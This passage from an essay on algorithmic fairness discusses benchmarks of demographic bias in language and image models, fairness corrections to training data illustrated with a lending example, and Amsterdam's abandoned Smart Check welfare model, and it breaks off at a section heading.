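Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, think that checking whether outputs depict a group accurately is not enough. They draw on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argues that justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that people can deal with one another as peers. This requires both a fair share of resources and recognition, which is freedom from entrenched cultural attitudes that treat some kinds of people as inferior. On this view, a generated picture that helps to keep a group in a lower position is unjust even if it is accurate.

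Engelmann and Susser take their main example from Safiya Noble's study of image search. At the time, searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses returned mostly women, which more or less matched the makeup of those professions in the US. Engelmann and Susser argue that such images may still reinforce the idea that women belong in jobs with less status and pay, which is a reason to show a less accurate mix. They admit there are reasonable arguments against this, including the value of reliable information.

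Another question is who has the authority to say what an accurate picture of a group is. Members of a religion or culture often disagree about its practices and boundaries. A developer who surveys them and trains a model on the average answer may make the majority's version the official one. Consulting more people makes the disagreement visible, but somebody still has to decide what the model will produce.

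The recognition argument covers harms that counting misses. A model could make exactly half its chief executives women and then describe all of those women in terms of their looks. Zheng and colleagues accept that portrayals can be stereotyped even when the mix matches its target. But the argument gives developers little help in choosing the mix. Engelmann and Susser say that no formula can settle this and that people must decide it through public debate. Until they do, every model will still show some mix of people as doctors and nurses. The argument is therefore more useful as a reason to depart from workforce shares in particular cases than as a replacement for targets.

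### Questions of fact and questions of value

Another answer is that the right comparison depends on what the user asked. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, which concern how the world is, from normative questions, which concern how it should be. A request for advice on whom to hire is normative, while a request for a picture of German soldiers in 1943 is descriptive, so Gemini's images should have matched the historical record.

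They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models ignored this distinction and gave higher scores to models that treated every group identically. So they wrote eight new tests with 2,000 questions each. Four are descriptive and cover religion in different countries, who works in which occupations, discrimination law and claims for asylum. The normative ones cover affirmative action, cultural appropriation and which of two statements is more harmful. In half of each test's questions, the model should distinguish between groups, and in the other half it should not. For example, a synagogue may prefer Jewish candidates when hiring a director to plan its policies, but most employers can't consider religion.

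Wang and colleagues use two scores. "Difference awareness" is the share of questions requiring a distinction between groups on which the model makes the right one. "Contextual awareness" measures how well the model limits its distinctions to those questions. Suppose a model correctly distinguishes the groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly distinguishes them in 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that treats all groups alike scores zero on difference awareness, though it could get a perfect score on many of the older tests.

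In a late 2024 evaluation of ten models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular older tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Attempts to remove bias often did harm. When the researchers added instructions such as a warning that considering any protected characteristic was illegal, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to differences made models distinguish between groups when they shouldn't have. The models tested are now old, but a general instruction to be unbiased doesn't specify which differences matter, whatever the model.

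The normative tests depend on values that some people reject. In one, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, but an opponent of affirmative action would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the tests that suit them instead of averaging all eight.

The distinction between facts and values also leaves the CEO prompt unresolved, though it settles many other cases. Wang and colleagues have a third category, "correlation" tests, for prompts that do not indicate whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, such as a request to complete the sentence "The woman worked as". A request for an imaginary CEO has the same ambiguity.

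Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *FACT-OR-FAIR* and try to measure both sides of it. They collected 19 US statistics, such as unemployment and life expectancy. Their objective questions ask which group has the highest or lowest figure. Their subjective questions ask for a guess about individuals, such as which of four people is least likely to have been involved in shoplifting. They think a fair model should answer the subjective questions at random, because a group's average is weak evidence about any one member.

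They prove that accuracy and variety conflict when a model faces the same question repeatedly. If there are *k* groups to choose from and the model is right a share *a* of the time, the greatest possible variety in its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

−[(1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)) + *a* log *a*] / log *k*

With four groups, a model that is always right has a variety score of 0, while one that is right half the time can reach 0.90. Factual questions don't need varied answers, so this trade-off is less worrying than it sounds. A model can be accurate on objective questions and even-handed on subjective ones. GPT-4o came fairly close to this for gender, answering 96% of objective questions correctly and scoring 0.98 out of 1 for fairness on subjective ones, but it answered only 55% of objective questions about race correctly.

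The fairness score depends on a disputable standard. Huang and colleagues give a perfect score to a model that answers "male" to every question, because the model treats questions about the highest and lowest figures alike. By that reasoning, a model that made every chief executive and every cleaner a woman could be perfectly fair. Zheng and colleagues' test would give it a poor score for both jobs.

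### Asking who is likely and who should

Wang and colleagues used different questions for facts and values, so their results can't show whether a model changes its answer when only the kind of question changes. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. They wrote 697 scenarios in hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two equally qualified people who, as in a matched-pair audit, differ only in traits such as race, sex, class or age. The researchers asked each model who was likely to get the better outcome, and separately who should get it.

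A model can reasonably predict that a white man will get a job ahead of an equally qualified Black woman, because employers discriminate, while recommending that they be treated equally. Bhargava and colleagues therefore calculate a separation score:

separation = share treated equally when asked who should − share treated equally when asked who is likely

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, +0.55. It treated the two people equally in 79% of cases when asked who should get the better outcome, but in about 24% when asked who was likely to get it. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged +0.52. GPT-5.5 averaged −0.14 because it usually treated the two people equally in both kinds of question, and sometimes did so more often when asked for a prediction.

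The instructions partly caused GPT-5.5's low score. In hiring and housing, the "should" prompt ended by telling the model it must select one candidate, so a model could treat the two equally only by refusing to choose. Without this instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to +0.02. Average separation across the six models was about zero in hiring and slightly negative in housing, compared with +0.68 in customer service.

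When the models had to choose, all six favoured whichever candidate came first. The main experiment always put the more privileged candidate first, which made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look biased towards privileged people. When it did not treat the two candidates equally, its recommendations averaged +0.61 on a scale from −1 (always favouring the disadvantaged candidate) to +1 (always favouring the privileged one). The researchers then reversed the order and found that, in hiring, position accounted for +0.80 and demographic traits for −0.11, a slight preference for the disadvantaged candidate. With the effect of order removed, all six models favoured the disadvantaged candidate. Anyone who uses a model to compare two applicants should therefore run the comparison in both orders.

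Small changes in wording also had large effects. In a simplified version of the prompts, removing one word such as "should" or "likely" moved a model's average separation by as much as 0.46 and changed the ranking, though no average changed sign. Giving the candidates names made equal answers about 6 percentage points less common. The exact scores therefore describe how models respond to particular prompts and are weaker evidence of how they would behave in general.

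A prediction that distinguishes between the candidates also raises the separation score even if it is false. In education, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly predicted that the disadvantaged student would do better, contrary to the general pattern of documented disparities. The recommendations raise a moral question too, since some people think that fairness requires favouring the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal. Bhargava and colleagues adopt equal treatment as their standard but do not try to settle that disagreement.

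### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people said what they wanted the characters for. Someone simulating a workforce needs characters in the same proportions as the real workforce, while someone illustrating a historical event needs characters who match the people who were there. Developers could let users state a purpose, or have the model prompt them for one when it would affect the output.

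For prompts with no stated purpose, it would help to know how the outputs affect the people who see them. Kay and colleagues, whose work van der Linden and colleagues extend, found that image search results affect people's ideas of who works in which jobs. Researchers could show different groups of people sets of generated images of chief executives in which 33%, 50% or 90% are women, then ask them to estimate the real share, and ask the students among them whether they would consider the career. The case for comparing outputs with workforce shares would be stronger if the sets distorted people's estimates and had no effect on ambitions, and weaker if they encouraged young women and misled hardly anyone.

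The sets might well do both. Somebody would then have to decide how much accurate beliefs matter compared with encouragement, and neither an experiment nor more data of the kind researchers already have can settle that. With another million generated characters and better labour statistics, researchers could measure more precisely what a model does and who has which job, but those measurements wouldn't show that the model's characters ought to match the workforce.

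Developers can act on some findings before the right comparison is settled. When 77% to 100% of the US chief executives a model generates are women, women are overrepresented relative to the workforce, the population and equal shares.

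## Whether changing the training data can meet a fairness standard

A developer may hope to meet a chosen fairness standard by changing the training data. Danks and London's healthcare example in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* supports this approach, since the builders train the algorithm on the distribution they want instead of the present one. Danks and London add that statisticians often choose a biased estimator on purpose, for example to get more stable results with small samples.

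This argument is a good reply to the view that inaccurate training data is always a mistake. But it assumes that training a model on a fairer distribution will make the model's decisions fairer, and the lending example shows that this may not happen.

Suppose the bank wants to train its model on data from a world without wage discrimination. It could use synthetic data, which is made up of artificial records that a program generates by imitating real ones, with any changes the developer wants. The bank generates 600 applicants for each group and gives group B the same incomes as group A, so each group has 400 high earners and 200 low earners. As before, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners repay. Both groups now have a base rate of 60%, and the data contains no sign that B is worse off.

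A model trained on these records still gives high earners a score of 0.8 and low earners 0.2, because it learns how likely people are to repay at each income, and the synthetic data didn't change that. Two-thirds of the real applicants from B still have low incomes, so the bank refuses them.

### Relabelling, resampling and reweighing

The best-known methods of changing data instead change how group and label are related. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) describe an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for senior posts. The bureau wants a model that learns what companies look for in a candidate, apart from race and sex. Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable labels, and try to reduce it to zero before training.

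Their first method changes some of the labels. They illustrate it with ten job applicants, of whom four of the five men and two of the five women were successful. A preliminary model scores everyone's chance of success. The method then relabels the rejected woman with the highest score, 40%, as successful and the successful man with the lowest score, 69%, as rejected, so that three of each sex are successful. It chooses people near the borderline to disturb the model as little as possible.

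If *d* is the difference in rates, the number of people to relabel in each group is:

*M* = *d* × *n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>)

For the bank, this is 0.2 × 600 × 600/1,200 = 60. The bank would relabel 60 of B's defaulters as repaying, starting with the 40 high earners, and 60 of A's repayers as defaulting, starting with the 40 low earners. Both groups' base rates become 50%. But every high earner in B now appears to repay and every low earner in A appears to default, so the model's estimated repayment rate rises from 80% to 83% for high earners and falls from 20% to 17% for low earners. The model relies slightly more on income, and the bank approves the same people as before.

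Resampling keeps the labels but changes how many records of each kind the data contains. The bank would drop 60 of A's repayers and 60 of B's defaulters, and duplicate 60 of A's defaulters and 60 of B's repayers, leaving 300 records in each of the four groups. It could choose the records at random or give priority to borderline cases.

Reweighing has much the same effect as random resampling, but keeps every record once and tells the training program to count some more heavily than others. The weight for people in group *g* with label *y* is the share of the data they would make up if group and label were unrelated, divided by the share they actually make up:

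weight = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

The bank's applicants are split evenly between the two groups, and half of all applicants repay, so each combination of group and repayment outcome would make up a quarter of the data, or 300 people.

| | Actual number | Number if repayment were unrelated to group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| A, defaults | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
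| B, repays | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| B, defaults | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |

Both groups' weighted base rates are 50%, so the data is free of discrimination by Kamiran and Calders's measure. But the model uses only income. Among high earners, the weighted number who repay is 320 × 0.83 + 160 × 1.25 ≈ 467 of 600, or 78%. Among low earners, it is 40 × 0.83 + 80 × 1.25 ≈ 133 of 600, or 22%. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank lends to the same 600 people as before.

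### Why the bank's decisions stay the same

Reweighing removes the link between group and repayment, but income still predicts repayment strongly, and A still has more high earners. *Through the Data Management Lens*, a 2021 comparison of fairness methods, explains that reweighing relies on predictions being reasonably close to the labels, an assumption that fails here. If the model predicted every weighted label correctly, its approvals would be as equal as the labels are. But it makes mistakes, and more of its wrongful approvals are in A, so its approvals are less equal than the labels.

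Reweighing works much better on a model that uses a feature only as a stand-in for group membership. If the bank ignored income and used postcodes that revealed only people's group, reweighing would replace the scores of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B with 0.5 for everybody. The method therefore suits the employment bureau, if its model has learned to favour men through hobbies or choice of school. It has little effect when a model uses a feature like income that predicts the outcome equally well within each group.

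Reweighing can also overcorrect. If the bank's model used group membership as well as income, reweighing would lead it to estimate a 73% chance of repayment for high earners in A and 86% for those in B, although 80% of high earners in each group repay. With a cutoff of 75%, the bank would then refuse every high earner in A.

The lending example is a hard case for these methods because no applicant is close enough to the cutoff for a small change to reverse the decision. Real datasets usually include such applicants, and Kamiran and Calders report that relabelling and borderline resampling reduced discrimination considerably when they tested their models on unaltered data. They claim only that a model trained on corrected data is "likely" to discriminate less.

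### Repairing the features

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, leave the labels unchanged and alter the features until they can't be used to predict anyone's group. To find out whether a dataset needs this, they train a program to predict each person's group from the other features. They measure its balanced error rate, the average of its error rates in the two groups, which is 50% for random guessing. They relate this rate to a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that flags cases where one group's selection rate is less than about 80% of another's. If a decision-maker selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, a gap that large is possible only if some program can predict people's groups with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8.

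For the bank, β is 1/3, so the limit is about 46%. Guessing that high earners belong to A and low earners to B is wrong for a third of each group, well below the limit. B's approval rate is in fact only half of A's. Reweighing raises the error rate to only 39%, still below the limit, because it only slightly weakens the link between group and income.

The repair gives each feature the same distribution in both groups while keeping people's order within their own group. The person with the tenth-highest income in B gets the same recorded income as the person with the tenth-highest in A. *Conscientious Classification* (2019) notes that this is harder with categories than with numbers. Since the bank records income only as high or low, it would have to randomly choose 100 of A's high earners to record as low earners and 100 of B's low earners to record as high earners. Each group would then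 have 300 people recorded as high earners and 300 as low earners.

On the repaired data, the model gives recorded high earners 0.70 and recorded low earners 0.30. If the bank repairs new applicants' incomes in the same way, it lends to 300 people from each group and achieves statistical parity. If it repairs only the training data, it still lends to the same 600 high earners. The change in approvals therefore comes entirely from altering new applicants' recorded incomes, and to do that the bank has to know each applicant's group. *Through the Data Management Lens* confirms that the published version of the method modifies both training and test data.

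### Constraints during training and adjustments afterwards

A developer can also leave the data as it is and build the standard into training, for example by penalising the model for differences between groups as well as for errors, or adjust a finished model's decisions, as Hardt and colleagues did with separate cutoffs. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy point out in *Does the End Justify the Means* (2023) that these approaches rest on different assumptions and lead to different outcomes, even when they aim at the same measure.

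Both aim at the decisions directly, so a developer is less likely to correct the data and see no effect. Constraints still can't make up for missing information. If the bank approves a share *h* of high earners and *l* of low earners without considering group, the gap between the groups' approval rates is (*h* − *l*)/3. The gap is zero only when *h* equals *l*, which means ignoring income. An income-only model can't satisfy parity in any other way, however much the bank alters the training data.

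### Models that exaggerate their data

The discussion so far has assumed that the learning algorithm adds no bias of its own. *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naive Bayes* (2022) cites a proof that discrimination can appear even when the training data has none, because changing the data does not remove bias that the algorithm adds.

The best-known example is from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but the model identified a man as the cook in only 16% of new cooking photographs. When a photograph doesn't show a person clearly, a model makes fewer errors by guessing the more common answer, so a two-to-one imbalance in the data can become a larger one in the predictions. Zhao and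 colleagues then constrained the predictions as a whole to stay closer to the training proportions, which raised the share of cooks identified as men to 20%.

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2019), Tianlu Wang and colleagues found that models trained on balanced photographs exaggerated the association of objects and activities with sex about as much as models trained on the original ones. They had balanced the photographs by selecting them so that each label appeared equally often with men and with women. They then tested how well a second program could guess the sex of the person in a photograph from the first model's predictions about objects or activities. The second program guessed better from the predictions than from the true labels, even after the researchers added errors to the labels to make the comparison fair.

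A likely reason is that photographs contain many things nobody has labelled. If pictures of women cooking include children more often than pictures of men cooking do, a model can learn to connect children with cooking, even if the developer has balanced the number of male and female cooks. To balance everything, the developer would need a list of everything in the pictures. Wang and colleagues had more success when they changed the training process to penalise the model when its internal workings revealed a person's sex.

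These models are old, and the size of the effect will differ in newer ones. But more recent evidence also gives little reason to think that adjusting group sizes alone would help much. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, removing a disadvantaged group's records made little difference on most datasets, so adding more would probably make little difference too.

### One repair for every later use

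In 2013, Zemel and colleagues proposed that one trustworthy organisation could correct a dataset and then let anybody train on it. They hoped that a fair representation of the data could make any learning algorithm fair. A representation is a rule that converts each person's record into another form, such as the repaired incomes, and model builders see only the converted version.

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fixed representation can guarantee statistical parity for every population, unless it forces every model built on it to treat everyone the same. If a model accepts some people and refuses others, a different population can have more of one group among those it accepts and more of the other among those it refuses, so the two groups are accepted at different rates.

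The bank's repair rule records a quarter of A's high earners as low earners and a quarter of B's low earners as high earners. Suppose a new branch uses the same rule, but only 100 of its 600 applicants from B have high incomes. The branch approves all 100 high earners and 125 of the 500 low earners, which is 37.5% of B's applicants, compared with 50% of A's. Lechner and colleagues note that loan applicants differ between branches, dates and loan amounts requested, so a rule designed for one set of applicants will often be applied to a different set.

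The result for equalized odds is stronger because it holds even if the population never changes. For example, no representation that allows accurate predictions of both loan repayment and insurance claims can guarantee equalized odds for both, except in special cases, such as when the groups have equal base rates on both. Lechner and colleagues also prove that adding the same feature can make one set of features fairer and another less fair, so nobody can certify a feature as harmless without knowing which other features a developer will combine it with.

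These proofs rule out a permanent, all-purpose correction, but a developer who knows the population and the task may still be able to correct the data for that case, as researchers had done successfully in earlier papers. The developer would have to recheck the correction whenever the applicants changed.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighing on Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to decide which applications for welfare benefits needed investigation. The Netherlands had good reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for finding fraud in childcare benefits had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

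The city gave its code, several versions of the model and extensive documentation to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, who investigated the project together. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep vulnerable people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. The city also wanted to reduce unwarranted investigations. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing.

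Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. It did not use sex, age or nationality, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city wrote in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

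The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two faults in it. The label, "investigation worthy", depended on caseworkers' judgment, and the city admitted that caseworkers could interpret the label differently. The data also came only from people whom the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of them were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the population receiving benefits. The data was already unrepresentative, so the project tests a correction applied on top of ordinary statistical bias.

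The city's fairness standard was that the model should wrongly flag the same share of every group. The city chose this standard because wrongful investigations do harm and no group should face more of them than another. This measure is easily confused with the false positive rate, which is the share wrongly flagged among only those people who should not have been flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives both measures for the original model.

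| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by the city's measure and 70% worse off by the false positive rate. The measures differ because more of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had the "investigation worthy" label (about 60%, against 47%), which left fewer people for the model to flag wrongly. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure on its own measure to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

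### Reweighing the data and testing it on applicants

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the difference by citizenship, the city found that the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. They had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

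The data scientists then reweighed the training data in the way Kamiran and Calders describe. Among applicants labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among everyone else. They did not try to correct for other characteristics. When they tested the new model, the difference by nationality had almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

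Even at this stage, the correction had side effects, including a substantially wider gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The model was already more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and reweighing increased that difference. Under Chouldechova's formula, a model cannot equalize every measure when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes trade-offs between measures as mathematically guaranteed.

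Several outside bodies, including the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its advice led the city to drop some features, such as age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighing by nationality might leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

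In 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at finding applications worth investigating. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing both of the original differences.

The model may have flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data were positive, which would lead it to predict too many positives elsewhere. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could easily have fixed this. The reversal is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the training data, in which case weights calculated for one population were wrong for the other, as we would expect from Lechner and colleagues' proof. The new investigators may also have judged cases differently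 from the old ones.

Chance could also account for some of it. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the women, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 80 women and 66 men. A gap of that size could easily occur even if the underlying rates were the same.

### Why the city stopped

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing when the results showed "enormous bias". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't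 discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it was finally abandoned in autumn 2024.

The city returned to its caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks this avoided the real question, because the old process is also biased. That is a fair objection to calling the end of the pilot a victory for fairness, but it doesn't show that the city should have kept the model, which was also no better at the task and led to more investigations.

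De Zwart thought the project was a mistake and suggested the city look for people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, lead author of *Does the End Justify the Means*, makes a similar point about fraud detection in general. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts argues that preventing discrimination requires dealing with its deeper causes instead of adding "some optimization on top", and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

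Amsterdam is a single case, and its data had faults that reweighing is not designed to correct. For privacy reasons, the city ran the journalists' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The project is therefore weak evidence about what reweighing can achieve in good conditions, but much stronger evidence that a model that passes a fairness test on old applications may fail it on new ones.

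### What would show that a data correction is enough

Correcting the training data is most promising when the data is wrong, as in the health-care cost study, because a developer can check the result against a second, trustworthy measure. When the data is accurate but people object to the conditions it describes, no such measure exists, and the developer has to show that the model's decisions meet a fairness standard chosen in advance.

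Amsterdam could have tested this by having the original model, the reweighed model and the caseworkers screen the same new applications. Investigators who didn't know the source of each flag would then have checked every flagged case and a random sample of the others. The sample is needed to estimate how many cases each method missed and its false positive rate.

The test would need to be much larger than the pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 8.25%, the figures in the example above, the city would need about 4,200 women and as many men. Checking smaller groups, such as migrant women, would require more applicants. If the reweighed model kept the differences within an agreed limit for several successive sets of applicants, and the original model did not, that would be good evidence that changing the data was enough for this task in this city. If a gap returned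 each time the applicants changed, that would be strong evidence against relying on data correction alone.

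## Whether fairness corrections cost accuracy and whom they help

A correction can pass fairness tests on several sets of applicants and still make decisions less accurate. Some researchers see this loss as a consequence of moving away from representative data. Others reply that developers measure the loss against records that are themselves in dispute. It is also unclear whether the people a correction favours end up better off.

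### The cost when the records are true

In the lending example, the records are true, so the fairness correction really does reduce accuracy. The bank makes 600 loans to high earners, and 480 borrowers repay. If it splits the 600 loans equally between the groups, 100 of B's low earners replace 100 of A's high earners, and only 420 borrowers repay. The bank now judges 70% of the 1,200 applicants correctly instead of 80%. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the equal split cuts the bank's profit by a third. If a default costs three times as much, the split turns the bank's profit into an equally large loss.

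How much a fairness correction reduces profit or accuracy depends on the fairness standard. Using American credit scores, Hardt and colleagues found that statistical parity would leave a hypothetical lender with 69.8% of its maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity. Better predictions would reduce the loss under equal opportunity, but Yeom and Tschantz showed that statistical parity lowers accuracy even when the uncorrected predictions are perfect.

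### The cost when the labels are wrong

Suppose the bank counts late payers as defaulters, as in the earlier variation. Only 60% of B's high earners appear to repay, although 80% do. The bank's cutoff of 0.7 implies that a default costs 2⅓ times what a repaid loan earns. According to the records, lending to B's 200 high earners loses the profit from about 67 repaid loans (120 − 80 × 2⅓). In fact, it gains the same amount (160 − 40 × 2⅓). A bank that trusted its records would think that a fairness correction approving these loans had reduced its profit, when the correction had increased it.

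*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) concludes from cases like this that if the labels encode past unfairness, so does any accuracy score based on them. A trade-off between fairness and accuracy is then partly a trade-off between fairness and unfairness.

To test how much this matters, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) built datasets with two labels for each person, one true and one biased, in *Unlocking Fairness*. They generated some of the data from scratch and based the rest on COMPAS records, treating the recorded rearrests as the truth and adding errors that depended on the protected attribute. They trained ordinary models and models with a parity correction on the biased labels, then scored all of them against both sets of labels.

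The fairer models sometimes looked less accurate than the ordinary model when tested against the biased labels. They were more accurate when tested against the true labels, and their advantage grew as the researchers added more bias.

These experiments mostly assume that the groups have equal true base rates. Wick and colleagues built equal rates into their generated data and selected COMPAS records so that the rates were equal there too. They admit that this can look like assuming the conclusion, but point out that a fair model need not be accurate, since one that approves people at random also satisfies parity. In a more informative test, on COMPAS records with different base rates, the corrections reduced true accuracy when the labels were slightly biased and improved it when they were badly biased. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the biased labels or the correction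 introduces more error.

*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal in a real dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. For models trained on the biased labels, greater fairness reduced accuracy on the biased test labels and increased it on the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is only one dataset, but it suggests the usual way of choosing between corrections can favour the wrong one.

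Wick and colleagues also skewed who was in the training data, so that it contained too few members of the protected group with positive labels. Two standard corrections, one of them reweighing, then overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A third method worked much better because it enforced parity on a separate set of records that was unlabeled but representative.

### Recovering the best classifier from biased data

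Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can sometimes completely undo the bias in training data. Suppose an employer has records of 750 applicants from group A and 250 from group B. Half of each group has strong qualifications. Among applicants with strong qualifications, 80% would succeed in the job, compared with 20% of the rest, so the best rule is to hire everyone with strong qualifications. But the records wrongly label half of group B's successes as failures.

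Of B's 125 strong applicants, 100 would succeed, but only 50 appear to in the records. A model that minimizes errors on the records will reject all 125, because that produces 50 apparent errors instead of 75. An equal opportunity constraint prevents this because a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, which adds 225 apparent errors in A to avoid 25 in B. With the constraint, the rule with the fewest apparent errors is also the best rule.

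The constraint works because the false labels are spread evenly among B's successes. The best rule hires 80% of the people in B who would succeed and 80% of those recorded as successes, so it appears to meet the constraint even on the biased records.

The theorem also covers missing records. Let *r* be B's share of the population and η the chance that someone's outcome differs from what the best rule predicts. Let β<sub>+</sub> and β<sub>−</sub> be the shares of B's successes and failures that remain in the data, and ν the share of the remaining successes with a false label. The constraint recovers the best rule if:

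(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β<sub>+</sub> − ηβ<sub>−</sub>] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β<sub>−</sub> − η(1 − 2ν)β<sub>+</sub>] > 0

In the hiring example, the left sides of the two conditions are 0.4 and 0.65. Both conditions hold however bad the bias is if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3. The constrained model rejects everyone if the first condition fails and accepts everyone if the second fails.

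Which correction works also depends on what is wrong with the data. Equalized odds can recover the best rule when successes are missing, but not when they are mislabeled as failures, because the mislabeling changes the apparent false positive rate. Reweighing can correct either fault alone but not always both together. For instance, if a quarter of B would succeed, but half of those successes are mislabeled and two-thirds of the true failures are missing, B's recorded success rate is still 25%, so reweighing makes no correction.

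Blum and Stangl consider parity inadequate for both false labels and a skewed selection of people. That seems too harsh for false labels, since the best rule in their model accepts the same share of each group. *How to be fair?* (2024) explains that false labels don't change the measured gap in approvals, whereas a skewed selection does.

All this assumes that the best rule accepts equal shares of both groups and is equally accurate for both, and that the bias affects B's successes evenly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to any population in which the most accurate rule is itself fair and meets a robustness condition. The bank's best rule isn't fair in this sense, because it approves 89% of the people in A who would repay and 67% of those in B.

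A fairness constraint can still help the bank that miscounts late payers, even though the theorem's conditions do not hold. Without a constraint, the bank lends only to A's high earners and makes a profit equal to that on 133 repaid loans. Under equal opportunity, it lends to three-quarters of A's high earners and all of B's. Its recorded profit then falls to 33, but its true profit rises to 167. Lending to every high earner would give the highest possible profit, 200, so the constraint corrects part of the error.

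### Why a held-out test set can't reveal the problem

If the bank holds back a random 300 of its 1,200 records to test its model, the late payers among them still have the wrong label. B's high earners will appear to repay about 60% of the time in both the training and test records, just as they would if the labels were correct and 60% really did repay. Because the two situations produce the same records, no test on those records can distinguish them, even though they require opposite decisions.

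*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on fairness methods often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. Claims that a correction lowers accuracy by a few points are therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked the labels for bias.

### What extra loans do to borrowers

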